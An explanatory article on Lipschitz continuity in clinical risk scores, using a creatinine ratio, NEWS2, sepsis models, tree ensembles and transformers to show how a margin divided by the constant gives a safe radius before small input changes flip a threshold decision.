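# Lipschitz continuity of clinical safety scores: when small input changes can flip a decision at a threshold

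## Clinical scores, decision thresholds and the smoothness assumption

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. In clinical artificial intelligence, this property usually appears as an assumption about safety scores. The reasoning is that if a small change in a patient's data can move the score only a little, trivial differences in the data will not change the decision based on that score.

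Many hospital decisions now rely on such scores. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores patients in the emergency department and on the wards from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when a score passes the hospital's chosen threshold. According to the developer, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

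### One patient, two blood tests

The mechanics are easier to check in a much simpler score. NHS England has mandated an algorithm that compares a patient's creatinine, a waste product the kidneys clear from the blood, with their own baseline. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, says in its quality standard *Response to acute kidney injury warning stage 2 test result* (2023) that a result of twice the baseline or more should bring a clinical review within 6 hours for anyone acutely ill or in hospital.

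Take an inpatient whose baseline is 80 micromoles per litre (µmol/L). The morning sample reads 158, which is 1.975 times the baseline. The laboratory repeats the test and gets 162, or 2.025 times. The patient may be in exactly the same state as before, yet the six-hour clock has started. (At 1.975 the patient already carries a milder warning, which begins at 1.5, so what has changed is the urgency.)

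The ratio is the score, written S(x) for a patient with input x. The threshold t, here 2, is the score at which the recommended action changes. The gate is the rule that compares the score with the threshold and lets an action proceed, blocks it or sends it to a clinician. The margin is the distance between score and threshold, |S(x) − t|, which is 0.025 for the morning sample. A perturbation is any change to the input, here the 4 µmol/L between the two readings. A flip is a change in the gate's decision caused by a perturbation.

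### The Lipschitz condition

A score is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a single laboratory value the distance is just the difference between two readings; for a photograph or a page of notes someone has to choose how to measure it.

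In the kidney rule, with the baseline fixed at 80, the score is x/80, so L is 1/80, or 0.0125 per µmol/L. The two readings differ by 4 µmol/L, so their scores differ by 0.05. Dividing the margin of 0.025 by L gives a safe radius of 2 µmol/L, and a perturbation smaller than that cannot flip the morning's decision.

Continuity is a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. If a score is continuous, a small enough change in the input keeps the change in the score within any chosen tolerance, but continuity doesn't specify how small the input change must be. The kidney ratio shows the difference when the baseline is also treated as an input, as it should be, because it comes from older blood tests with their own errors. With creatinine held at 160 and a baseline of b, the score 160/b is continuous for every positive b, and its slope has size 160/b². That is 0.025 per µmol/L at a baseline of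 80, 0.1 at 40 and 0.4 at 20. The slope grows without bound as b approaches zero, so no single L works for all positive baselines, but L = 0.1 is enough if baselines below 40 are excluded.

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs the score might receive, while a local one holds only for inputs near one patient's. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the standard result that a differentiable score's constant equals its steepest slope anywhere in the region of possible inputs, provided that region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). They also correct an earlier paper's constant for the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability, from 1 to 1/4.

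Suppose a sepsis model passes a patient's lactate level through a sigmoid with a weight of 1.2 per mmol/L. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1.2/4 = 0.3 per mmol/L, a slope the score reaches only at a probability of 50%. If a hospital alerts at 10%, the slope at that threshold is only 1.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.11. For all inputs within half a mmol/L of a patient at 10%, the local constant is about 0.17. The global constant holds for every patient, but the bound it gives for this one is nearly twice as large as necessary. The local constant gives a tighter bound that applies only within that half-unit range.

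### Where small input changes come from

Perturbations need no attacker and no malfunction. Ordinary care produces them all the time.

- Laboratory analysers scatter. Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, took 22 months of routine quality-control readings from 29 Malaysian clinic laboratories and found a typical scatter for creatinine of 3.5% at a low concentration and 2.7% at a higher one. If the example patient's true level is 158 µmol/L, a scatter of 2.7% puts roughly one repeat reading in three at 160 or above, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.
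- The body itself fluctuates within a day. Kong, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation in the serum and urine kidney injury markers*, drew blood from 31 healthy volunteers every 4 hours and measured a within-person variation in creatinine of 7.4%, on top of 2.7% from the analyser. With both at work, the chance that a second sample from the example patient crosses the threshold rises to about 44%.
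- Rounding can be enough on its own. A laboratory that reports creatinine in milligrams per decilitre to one decimal place works in steps of about 8.8 µmol/L, so it can shift a value by up to 4.4.
- A change of device may push every reading the same way. Researchers in Guatemala who tested people before and after work shifts found that a portable meter overstated the rate of kidney injury until they corrected its readings against laboratory values, as *Unadjusted point of care creatinine results overestimate acute kidney injury incidence* reports.
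- Two photographs of one skin lesion differ in angle, lighting and focus. In cardiology, Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim (2026), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, point to differences between ECG machines and between MRI scanners.
- A clinician may record a diagnosis under another code, or leave it out. *Epidemiology of AKI* puts the incidence of acute kidney injury about ten times higher by creatinine criteria than by diagnosis codes, because a code depends on somebody recognising the condition. Diagnoses are among the Epic sepsis score's inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.
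- Wording varies too. "No evidence of pneumonia" and "pneumonia unlikely" may describe the same chest X-ray, but a model that reads the notes receives two different texts.

Laboratory medicine has long used the reference change value, the smallest difference between two numeric results that noise alone would rarely produce. It combines the analyser's scatter with within-person variation. For creatinine, Kong and colleagues put it at 21.9%, while Ridzuan and colleagues put it at 14% to 16%, using a lower published figure for biological variation. Kong's group attributes its higher variation to sampling around the clock. Both estimates describe people in a steady state, so they apply only roughly to a patient with failing kidneys. Even so, the example patient's two readings differ by 2.5%, far below either estimate.

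A fixed threshold for change can be smaller than ordinary variation in some patients and larger in others. One widely used criterion for acute kidney injury is a rise in serum creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL (26.5 µmol/L) within 48 hours. That is a 33% rise from a baseline of 80 µmol/L, well beyond the reference change value, but only 13% from a baseline of 200 µmol/L in someone with chronic kidney disease, which ordinary variation can produce. CLN, a laboratory-medicine magazine, cites false-positive rates for this criterion as high as 30.5% among people with chronic kidney disease, and reports that new professional guidance proposes different thresholds for that reason.

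How many decisions flip also depends on how many patients are near the threshold. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) proves that when a model is altered, every flip comes either from a case already within ε of the threshold or from a score that moved by more than ε, for any tolerance ε. The same holds when the inputs are altered. Even if every change is tiny, many decisions can therefore flip when many cases are close to the threshold. In sepsis screening, most cases are not close. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations with an alert threshold of 25 and found that the median patient's highest score was 3. But repeated scoring makes a flip more likely. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues counted a median of 93 scores per patient. If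 an alert fires on the first score above the threshold, noise has 93 chances to trigger it in a patient whose score would otherwise stay just below.

### The appeal of a single number

A developer can test a model against the perturbations on such a list, but the results cover only those perturbations. Ahmad and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of deep learning in cardiology and note that a model robust to one kind of disturbance, such as random noise, may fail under another. They found that most studies validated their models only on internal data, and that few offered any guarantee of robustness.

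A Lipschitz constant would fill that gap with one number. It bounds the effect of every perturbation of a given size, including those from a scanner the hospital has not yet bought, provided the change is small under the chosen distance. Using it doesn't require knowing what caused the change. Ahmad and colleagues base their robustness argument on this constant, reasoning that a larger margin or a smaller constant means it takes a larger perturbation to change the prediction. Luo and colleagues go further and call Lipschitz continuity a fundamental principle for building and analysing trustworthy neural networks.

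The assumption is also easy to state. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) calls it "a mild assumption" and derives from it an upper bound on how far a disturbance can shift a language model's choice of actions. The bound grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant L, so doubling L quadruples it. Assuming that some L exists is mild for many functions, but it leaves the size of L open. L could be 0.1 or 10,000, and at 10,000 the bound may be too loose to exclude anything.

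### What a stability argument has to establish

An argument that a clinical decision is stable must therefore first show that the score is Lipschitz, which cannot be inferred from the model's accuracy. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, which is smooth in its numeric inputs unless the software sorts them into bins beforehand. The second is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many yes-or-no splits, so its score changes in steps rather than continuously. Wong and colleagues found the second version better on every measure at all four health systems in their study.

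If the score passes, the next check is whether L is small relative to the margin. The kidney rule is as well behaved as a score can be, and its constant is known exactly, but a difference of 4 µmol/L still flips the decision because the patient began only 2 µmol/L from the threshold. A patient at 120 µmol/L, with the same baseline and the same L, would be 40 µmol/L from the threshold. L has to be judged against the margin because its size depends on the score's units. Expressing the ratio as a percentage makes both L and the margin a hundred times larger without changing any decision. The margin also depends on where people put the threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37, each on a version of the model tuned to local patients. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* notes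 that the criteria behind clinical decision limits are often arbitrary.

The Lipschitz constant L does not measure whether a score is right. A score that gave every patient a 10 would have a Lipschitz constant of zero and would never flip, but it would be useless. Real scores can also be stable and wrong. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues counted six false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, and 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour. A patient who scores 60 all day but never develops sepsis produces a stable false alarm, far above the threshold. The kidney rule can err the other way, by missing lost kidney function. Kong and colleagues note that creatinine starts to rise only once the kidneys' filtration rate has dropped below half. Until then, the ratio can stay near 1, far from the threshold, in a patient who has already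 lost much of their kidney function.

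## Measuring how far apart two patient inputs are, and which scores are Lipschitz

In the kidney example, L was 0.0125 per µmol/L, and the number is meaningful only with its unit. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) defines the Lipschitz condition for any pair of distances, one between inputs and one between outputs, so L has a value only once both distances are chosen.

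### One score in two units

Changing the unit of creatinine changes L without changing any patient's decision. Many American laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. The example patient's baseline of 80 µmol/L becomes 0.905 mg/dL, and the morning reading of 158 µmol/L becomes 1.787 mg/dL. The ratio is still 1.975, but L is now 1/0.905, or 1.105 per mg/dL, 88.4 times the old figure. The safe radius is 0.025/1.105 = 0.0226 mg/dL, which converts back to the same 2 µmol/L.

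The choice of units cancels out when a score has one input, but with several inputs it can change what the guarantee covers. Suppose the sepsis model that gives lactate a weight of 1.2 per mmol/L also takes in creatinine, with a weight of 0.01 per µmol/L, and the developer uses straight-line distance. L is then 0.30 with creatinine in µmol/L and 0.37 with creatinine in mg/dL. For a patient with a margin of 0.15, the safe radius is 0.50 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. If only creatinine changes, the first radius covers a shift of 0.5 µmol/L and the second a shift of 36 µmol/L. The radii differ this much because, under the first distance, a trivial creatinine change of 1 µmol/L is equal to a large lactate change of 1 mmol/L.

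Developers often avoid arbitrary units by dividing each input by its standard deviation across patients. This puts the inputs on a common scale, but the scale reflects how much patients differ from one another, not how much a repeat test would differ from the first. The scale also depends on where the patients are treated. If the standard deviation of creatinine is 30 µmol/L on a general ward and 200 µmol/L on a kidney unit, a change of 20 µmol/L has a size of 0.67 on the general ward and 0.1 on the kidney unit.

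Dividing the distance by measurement error is more useful here. Kong and colleagues measured within-person and analyser variation, which combine to a typical scatter of about 7.9%, or 12 µmol/L at a reading of 158. The example patient's safe radius of 2 µmol/L is 0.16 times that scatter. For the patient at 120 µmol/L, the distance to the threshold is more than four times the typical scatter at that reading.

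Because this scatter is a percentage, the natural distance is a difference between logarithms. Using logarithms also fixes the kidney score, which had no finite L when the baseline could be close to zero. If we replace the ratio with its logarithm, ln x − ln b, and the threshold of 2 with ln 2, every decision stays the same. The score then changes by no more than the change in ln x plus the change in ln b, so L is 1 for every positive baseline. Whether a score is Lipschitz can therefore depend on the scales chosen for its inputs and output.

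### Codes and missing values

Diagnosis codes have no natural spacing. The simplest distance counts the codes that differ between two records, which makes unspecified acute kidney failure (N17.9 in the ICD-10 classification) as far from acute kidney failure with tubular necrosis (N17.0) as from a broken hip (S72.0). A developer can instead count the steps up the classification's hierarchy to a shared heading. This brings the two kidney codes together but separates other codes with similar meanings. For example, the American version of ICD-10 files diabetic kidney disease under diabetes and chronic kidney disease under the urinary system, though one patient may qualify for both.

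If the distance is a count, the smallest possible change is 1, and L is the most the score can change when one code changes. A finite L is then easy to get, but it means little unless one step in the count corresponds to something like one clerical difference.

Missing values also make distance hard to define. Software often fills in a missing lactate with a typical value, say 1.5 mmol/L, and sets a separate marker to show that nobody measured it. Two otherwise identical patients, one with a measured lactate of 1.5 and one with no test, then differ only in the marker. If the distance ignores the marker, it is zero, and a Lipschitz score must be the same for both patients, whatever the value of L. If the distance includes the marker, someone has to decide how many mmol/L of lactate a difference in the marker should count as.

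### Images and text

For images, developers mostly use two distances, which Luo and colleagues define for any list of numbers. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, a greyscale scan might have 512 by 512 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole scan by 0.01, which few people would notice, is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 5.12 in ℓ2. Erasing a faint spot that may be a nodule, 5 pixels wide and 5 high with a contrast of 0.2, is a change of 0.2 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2. Erasing the spot is therefore the smaller change in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ it is 20 times as large as the brightening. A score that is Lipschitz under one distance is also Lipschitz under the other, because ℓ2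 on a scan of this size is always between 1 and 512 times ℓ∞. However, switching distances can change L by a factor of up to 512.

Distance is harder to measure between texts. One option is to count the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Changing "no evidence of pneumonia" to "evidence of pneumonia" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while changing the original phrase to "pneumonia unlikely" takes four edits and roughly keeps the meaning.

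Another option is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words. Sentences of different lengths produce different numbers of lists, so *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. An embedding distance may place paraphrases close together, but how well it does so depends on the model. Also, a small L from embedding to score doesn't limit how far changing one word can move the embedding.

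### An earlier Lipschitz demand, and the same missing distance

Research on discrimination ran into this difficulty before clinical AI did. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment, and wrote the principle as a Lipschitz condition. A classifier M gives each person x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and for every pair of people

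D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. No L appears because d absorbs it.

The rule needs to assign probabilities because a definite yes and a definite no are at distance 1. If every answer were definite, any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same one, and so would everyone in a chain of such people linking a healthy patient to a very sick one. A kidney rule that met the condition would have to raise the chance of a six-hour review gradually, perhaps from 0 at a ratio of 1.9 to 1 at 2.1, and then draw lots. Dwork and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds after any later processing of the drawn outcome. It does not hold if a gate compares the probability itself with a threshold, since that brings back a definite yes or no.

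They called justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply a distance that was public and open to revision. For health care they pointed to AALIM, a cardiology system that looks for similar past patients using heart ultrasound, ECGs and doctors' reports, but noted that it did not yet provide the distance they needed. They also considered asking an expert panel to judge how far apart selected pairs of people were, and estimating the other distances from the answers. Ten years later, *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) still asked how anyone comes up with such a metric, and mentioned a human arbiter as one alternative to imposing it from outside.

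*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the Lipschitz condition by adding a small tolerance τ. A clinical score could meet this relaxed condition and still jump by as much as τ, which is enough to flip the decision for any patient whose score is less than τ from the threshold.

### Logistic regression

Plain logistic regression is Lipschitz once the distance is fixed. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so L is a quarter of the square root of the sum of the squared weights under ℓ2, and a quarter of the sum of their absolute values under ℓ∞. In the lactate and creatinine model, with creatinine in mg/dL, L is 0.37 under ℓ2 and 0.52 under ℓ∞.

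Two common variations are not Lipschitz if inputs can be arbitrarily large. One includes a product term, such as age multiplied by lactate, which makes the effect of lactate grow with age. Human age is limited, so in practice L is finite but larger. The other reports the result as odds instead of a probability. Odds are an exponential function of the weighted sum, and Kim and colleagues give the exponential as a standard example of a function with no Lipschitz constant. Switching to odds doesn't change which patients are selected if the threshold is converted too, for example from 10% to odds of 1 to 9.

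### Points scores and NEWS2

Hospitals across England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which converts bedside readings into points and adds them up. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), which publishes it, sets the threshold for urgent clinical review at a total of 5 and for emergency review at 7. The table gives the largest jump in points between neighbouring values of each reading, based on the College's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

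| Reading | Neighbouring values | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 and 21 | 0 and 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 219 and 220 | 0 and 3 |
| Pulse per minute | 40 and 41 | 3 and 1 |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 and 35.1 | 3 and 1 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91 and 92 | 3 and 2 |
| Supplemental oxygen | no and yes | 0 and 2 |
| Consciousness | alert and newly confused | 0 and 3 |

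A patient has a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.4 °C and a systolic pressure of 105, each worth 1 point. The patient takes 20 breaths a minute, which scores 0, as do the other measurements, so the total is 3. One more breath per minute raises the total to 5, and the patient needs urgent review. A nurse who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result can cause this change by miscounting a single breath.

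NEWS2 is a step function, so its score stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps. Suppose a monitor reports breathing rates with decimals and the software rounds them, so that the jump falls at 20.5 breaths per minute. Readings of 20.49 and 20.51 differ by 0.02, and their scores differ by 2 points, a ratio of 100. For readings of 20.499 and 20.501, the ratio is 1,000. It grows without limit as the two readings approach the jump from opposite sides, so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

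When readings are whole numbers, two different readings are at least 1 apart, so the rate can't grow in this way. For breathing, L is 2 points per breath. The example patient's margin is 2, so the safe radius is 1 breath. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than that, which for whole-number readings means no change at all.

For this patient the guarantee is right. But another patient with a total of 3 might breathe 14 times a minute. The margin and L are the same, so the safe radius is again 1, although the nearest breathing rate that would flip the decision is 8, six breaths a minute away. L reflects the steepest step anywhere on the scale, and most patients are far from that step. A local constant does better because it is zero between 12 and 20 breaths a minute, where the points don't change.

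A step in the points does not necessarily match a step in the patient's risk, because the College's working group set the weights by reviewing earlier scoring systems and adjusting them based on its members' clinical opinion.

### Tree ensembles and their glitches

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is creatinine at most 130?", and ends at a fixed number. An ensemble of trees, such as the second Epic Sepsis Model, is therefore also a step function, with jumps wherever a tree splits an input. If the inputs are continuous, two patients on either side of a split can be arbitrarily close and still get different scores, so L is infinite.

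The developer wants some of those jumps, since a model that separates high risk from low needs its score to change somewhere. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more suspicious pattern, a glitch, in which the score jumps up and then back down, or down and then back up, as a single feature increases. Their definition compares three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that are identical except for that feature, which increases from the first to the last. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺.

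Their clearest case comes from a model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant from a needle sample. One feature describes the indentations in the outlines of cells, and more of them usually suggest cancer. As that feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the model's output falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the sample, clear it and flag it again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was anomalous. However, the published list of fixed values includes a standard error of −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so either the minus sign is a misprint or no real patient could have this record.

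The study proves that a score with Lipschitz constant L has no glitch of magnitude above L/2. The middle input divides the distance between the outer two into two parts, and each jump is at most L times its part. The shorter part is at most half the whole distance, so the smaller jump is at most L/2 times that distance. For a tree ensemble L is infinite, so the bound doesn't rule out glitches of any size. The converse is false, since the exponential function always increases and therefore has no glitches, yet it has no finite L.

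A glitch isn't always an error. NEWS2 gives 3 points for 8 breaths a minute, 0 for 15 and 3 for 25, which fits the definition of a glitch, with a magnitude of about 0.18 points per breath. This is deliberate because very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. Telling such cases apart from the breast-lump example requires both the magnitude and a clinician's judgement.

A glitch can occur only where the ensemble splits the same feature at two or more points, and Chandra and colleagues use this fact to search for glitches. (They state that the splits must be in different trees, but one tree that splits twice on a feature is enough.) Their tool, Vikriti, encodes every split and final value as linear constraints, makes three copies, one for each input, and passes the problem to an optimisation solver. The general problem is NP-complete, even for trees only four questions deep, so no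 known method is fast in every case. Finding the largest glitch in a heart-failure model with 700 trees took about an hour.

They found glitches in almost every model they examined. All three features of the heart-failure model had one, as did all eight features of a diabetes model. In a version of the diabetes model trained to resist small perturbations, six of the eight features still had glitches, but the largest fell from 0.112 to 0.022. The magnitudes should be read with some caution, because the breast-lump example comes to about 130 in the feature's original units by the study's definition. The largest glitch listed for the breast-cancer model, found before the search ran out of time, is 0.1, and rescaling the feature doesn't bring the two figures close.

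These counts also don't measure how many patients are affected, because the solver searches every combination of inputs, including ones that no patient has. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data were scarce, but have not yet tested this. When they searched only near real test cases, they found 392 places where a small change flipped the perturbation-resistant diabetes model's prediction, and 389 of these had training patients with both outcomes nearby. The same search found 23 glitches.

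### Neural networks

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each weighted sum can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and the ReLU never stretches it. Multiplying the factors gives a finite bound on L, and Kim and colleagues note that the same holds for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images. The bound can still be very large. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 give a bound of 59,049. Tighter bounds take more work to calculate.

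Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use self-attention, which replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products, so the inputs multiply one another, much as age and lactate do in a product term. Kim and colleagues prove that this version is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs under any ℓp distance.

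Their proof is easiest to follow when each word is a single number. If one word has the value 0, all its dot products are 0, so every word gets equal weight and the output for that word is the average of all the words. With a scaling weight of 1, moving that word slightly away from 0 changes its output at a rate equal to the variance of all the words plus 1/n, where n is the number of words. For three words with values 0, r and −r, the rate is (2r² + 1)/3. This is 1 when r is 1, 67 when r is 10 and 6,667 when r is 100, and it grows without limit as r increases.

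Kim and colleagues also designed a variant that computes the weights from distances between vectors instead of dot products. It is Lipschitz on all inputs, although their bound on its Lipschitz constant grows slowly with the length of the text.

Standard self-attention has a finite L if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but L depends on that range. In the three-word example, it grows with the square of the largest value allowed. Text length matters too. Luo and colleagues list two published bounds on L for inputs of limited size. If a clinical note becomes four times as long and the size limit stays the same, one bound roughly doubles and the other grows about sixteenfold.

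*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded range is no great limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. A finite input set does guarantee that some L exists, even for a tree ensemble, since computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, but that L can be large. If the software records creatinine to the nearest 0.01 µmol/L and a split moves the score by 0.2, L is at least 20 per µmol/L. For a patient with a margin of 0.1, the safe radius is then at most 0.005 µmol/L, half the smallest change the software can record.

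## When a limit on the score's slope keeps the decision fixed

Every safe radius so far has come from dividing a margin by L, and the proof that this works is short. Take a patient whose score S(x) is not exactly at the threshold t, and a perturbed input x′ whose distance from x is less than the margin divided by L. That distance multiplied by L is then smaller than the margin. Under the Lipschitz condition the score cannot change by more than L times the distance, so

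|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) < |S(x) − t|

The score moves by less than its distance from the threshold. It stays on the same side, and the gate makes the same decision.

Ahmad and colleagues state this result for clinical classifiers. In their version, the threshold is fixed at 0.5, and the smallest perturbation that changes a yes-or-no prediction is at least the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Many clinical thresholds are much lower, and the margin must be measured from the threshold the hospital uses. For a patient who scores 0.13 at a hospital that acts at 0.10, measuring from 0.5 would give a margin of 0.37 instead of 0.03 and overstate the safe radius about twelvefold.

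A developer who doesn't know L exactly can use any number that is certain to be at least as large. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that an upper bound on the constant gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a decision. Overestimating L makes the radius smaller than it could be but still valid, while underestimating it can make the radius so large that the decision could change within it.

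Some systems compare several scores with each other instead of comparing one score with a threshold. A triage tool might score discharge, a ward bed and intensive care separately and recommend the option with the highest score. *ReplayLens* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, works out the safe radius for this case as the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L. The divisor is 2L because the highest score may fall while the second-highest rises. With a gap of 0.2 and an L of 0.5 for each score, the safe radius is 0.2, whereas dividing by L alone would give 0.4.

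### Ties at the threshold

The inequality is strict because a perturbation of exactly margin/L can put the score on the threshold, where the gate's rule for ties determines the decision. In the kidney example, patients at 158 and 162 µmol/L both have a safe radius of 2 µmol/L, and a reading of 160 puts either of them exactly on the threshold. The warning applies at the threshold, so the decision flips for the first patient but not the second. Such ties are common when laboratories report whole numbers.

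A guarantee for only one side of the threshold can therefore include the full radius. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) guarantees that a gate keeps accepting an input for perturbations up to and including margin/L, because a score exactly at the threshold still passes. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, protect decisions on both sides and require the margin to be strictly larger than the greatest possible change in the score.

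### A logistic example

A perturbation smaller than margin/L cannot flip the decision, and a larger one may not flip it either. It may push the score away from the threshold, or change two inputs whose effects on the score cancel out. The score's slope near this patient may also be much smaller than L.

Suppose a logistic model estimates the risk of kidney injury from creatinine and age, both measured in standard deviations from the average patient. The weights are 1.2 for creatinine and 1.6 for age. The hospital acts on scores of 0.10 or higher, and one patient scores 0.13, so the margin is 0.03.

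The global constant L is √(1.2² + 1.6²)/4 = 2/4 = 0.5, so the safe radius is 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 standard deviations.

That slope of 0.5 occurs only at a score of 0.50. To fall from 0.13 to 0.10, the score must pass through every value in between, and the steepest slope in that range is 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.226, at 0.13. The input must therefore move a distance of at least 0.03/0.226, or about 0.13. Steeper slopes at higher scores don't change this minimum, because a path that goes higher must still come back down through the same range.

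The exact distance is also easy to calculate for a model this simple. The weighted sum that goes into the sigmoid is −1.901 at a score of 0.13 and −2.197 at 0.10, a difference of 0.296. The sum changes fastest, by 2 per standard deviation, when creatinine and age move in proportion to their weights. The nearest input that flips the decision is therefore 0.296/2, or about 0.15 standard deviations away.

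These distances allow creatinine and age to change together. A repeat blood test changes only creatinine, and the distances are then longer.

| Method | Creatinine and age both change (standard deviations) | Only creatinine changes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Global constant | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Steepest slope between the two scores | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Exact distance | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The global constant gives less than half the true distance in both columns. Patients with equal margins can also be at different distances from the threshold. A patient who scores 0.07 has the same margin of 0.03 and the same L, but the exact distance to the threshold is 0.19 instead of 0.15 because the curve is flatter at low scores.

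### The same distance in creatinine

*Routine serum creatinine measurements* gives the variation in creatinine between people as 14.7% and the variation within one person as 6.0%. Together with a few per cent of analyser scatter, these make a standard deviation of about 16% across single readings. If the average is 0.90 mg/dL, that is 0.145 mg/dL. For a patient with average creatinine, the decision flips if the reading falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is 0.036 mg/dL (3.2 µmol/L), or 4% of the average.

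Ordinary variation is larger than that. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, a study of laboratory quality control, combines an analyser scatter of 2.5% with a within-person variation of 4.7% to get a typical scatter of 5.3%, which is 0.048 mg/dL at this patient's level. If the first reading was the patient's true level and errors follow a bell curve, a second reading has about a 23% chance of being low enough to cancel the alert. The chance is 22% with the lower within-person figure that Ridzuan and colleagues use, and 31% with the higher one that Kong and colleagues measured.

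The laboratory would probably not notice anything odd, because its delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one, flags only differences of more than 19%. Changing laboratories adds more variation. In *Assessing laboratory performance for markers of kidney injury/function*, which covers 4,927 mostly Brazilian laboratories, results typically varied by about 3.4% even with enzymatic methods, which were among the most consistent.

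The answer depends heavily on which patients' standard deviation the model uses. With the same weights and a general ward's standard deviation of 30 µmol/L (0.34 mg/dL), the decision flips after a fall of 7.4 µmol/L (0.084 mg/dL). That is 1.7 times the typical scatter for a patient at 80 µmol/L, and the chance that a second sample cancels the alert drops to about 4%. Both versions of the model have the same L (0.5) and the same safe radius (0.06 standard deviations).

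### Why a small constant proves nothing by itself

Suppose the developer divides every score and the threshold by ten. The patient's score falls from 0.13 to 0.013, the threshold from 0.10 to 0.010, and L from 0.5 to 0.05. No decision changes, because S(x)/10 reaches t/10 exactly when S(x) reaches t. The margin shrinks to 0.003, so the safe radius is 0.003/0.05 = 0.06 standard deviations, as before. The developer can make L as small as they like by repeating the division, without changing the safe radius.

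Ahmad and colleagues' advice to seek a lower constant therefore helps only if the margins don't shrink in proportion. If a method lowers L by scaling all the scores towards the threshold, it takes the same input change as before to flip a decision.

A larger L can come with a better guarantee. If the logistic model outputs the weighted sum itself (the logarithm of the odds) instead of a probability, and the hospital converts its threshold to −2.197, every patient gets the same decision as before. L is now 2, four times the original figure, but the margin is 0.296, and dividing it by 2 gives a safe radius of 0.148, the exact distance. The radius is exact because the slope is the same everywhere on the log-odds scale, whereas L on the probability scale comes from a steep region far from this patient.

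Comparing two models by their Lipschitz constants is informative only if their scores are on the same scale and their margins are similar. Comparing their safe radii for the same patients, using the same distance measure, avoids this problem.

### No useful gate is stable for every input

However small L is, some possible patients will have no safe radius. If the input space is connected, with no gaps, an input that scores below the threshold t can be changed gradually into one that scores above it. A continuous score must equal t somewhere along the way. At that point the margin is zero, and so is the safe radius.

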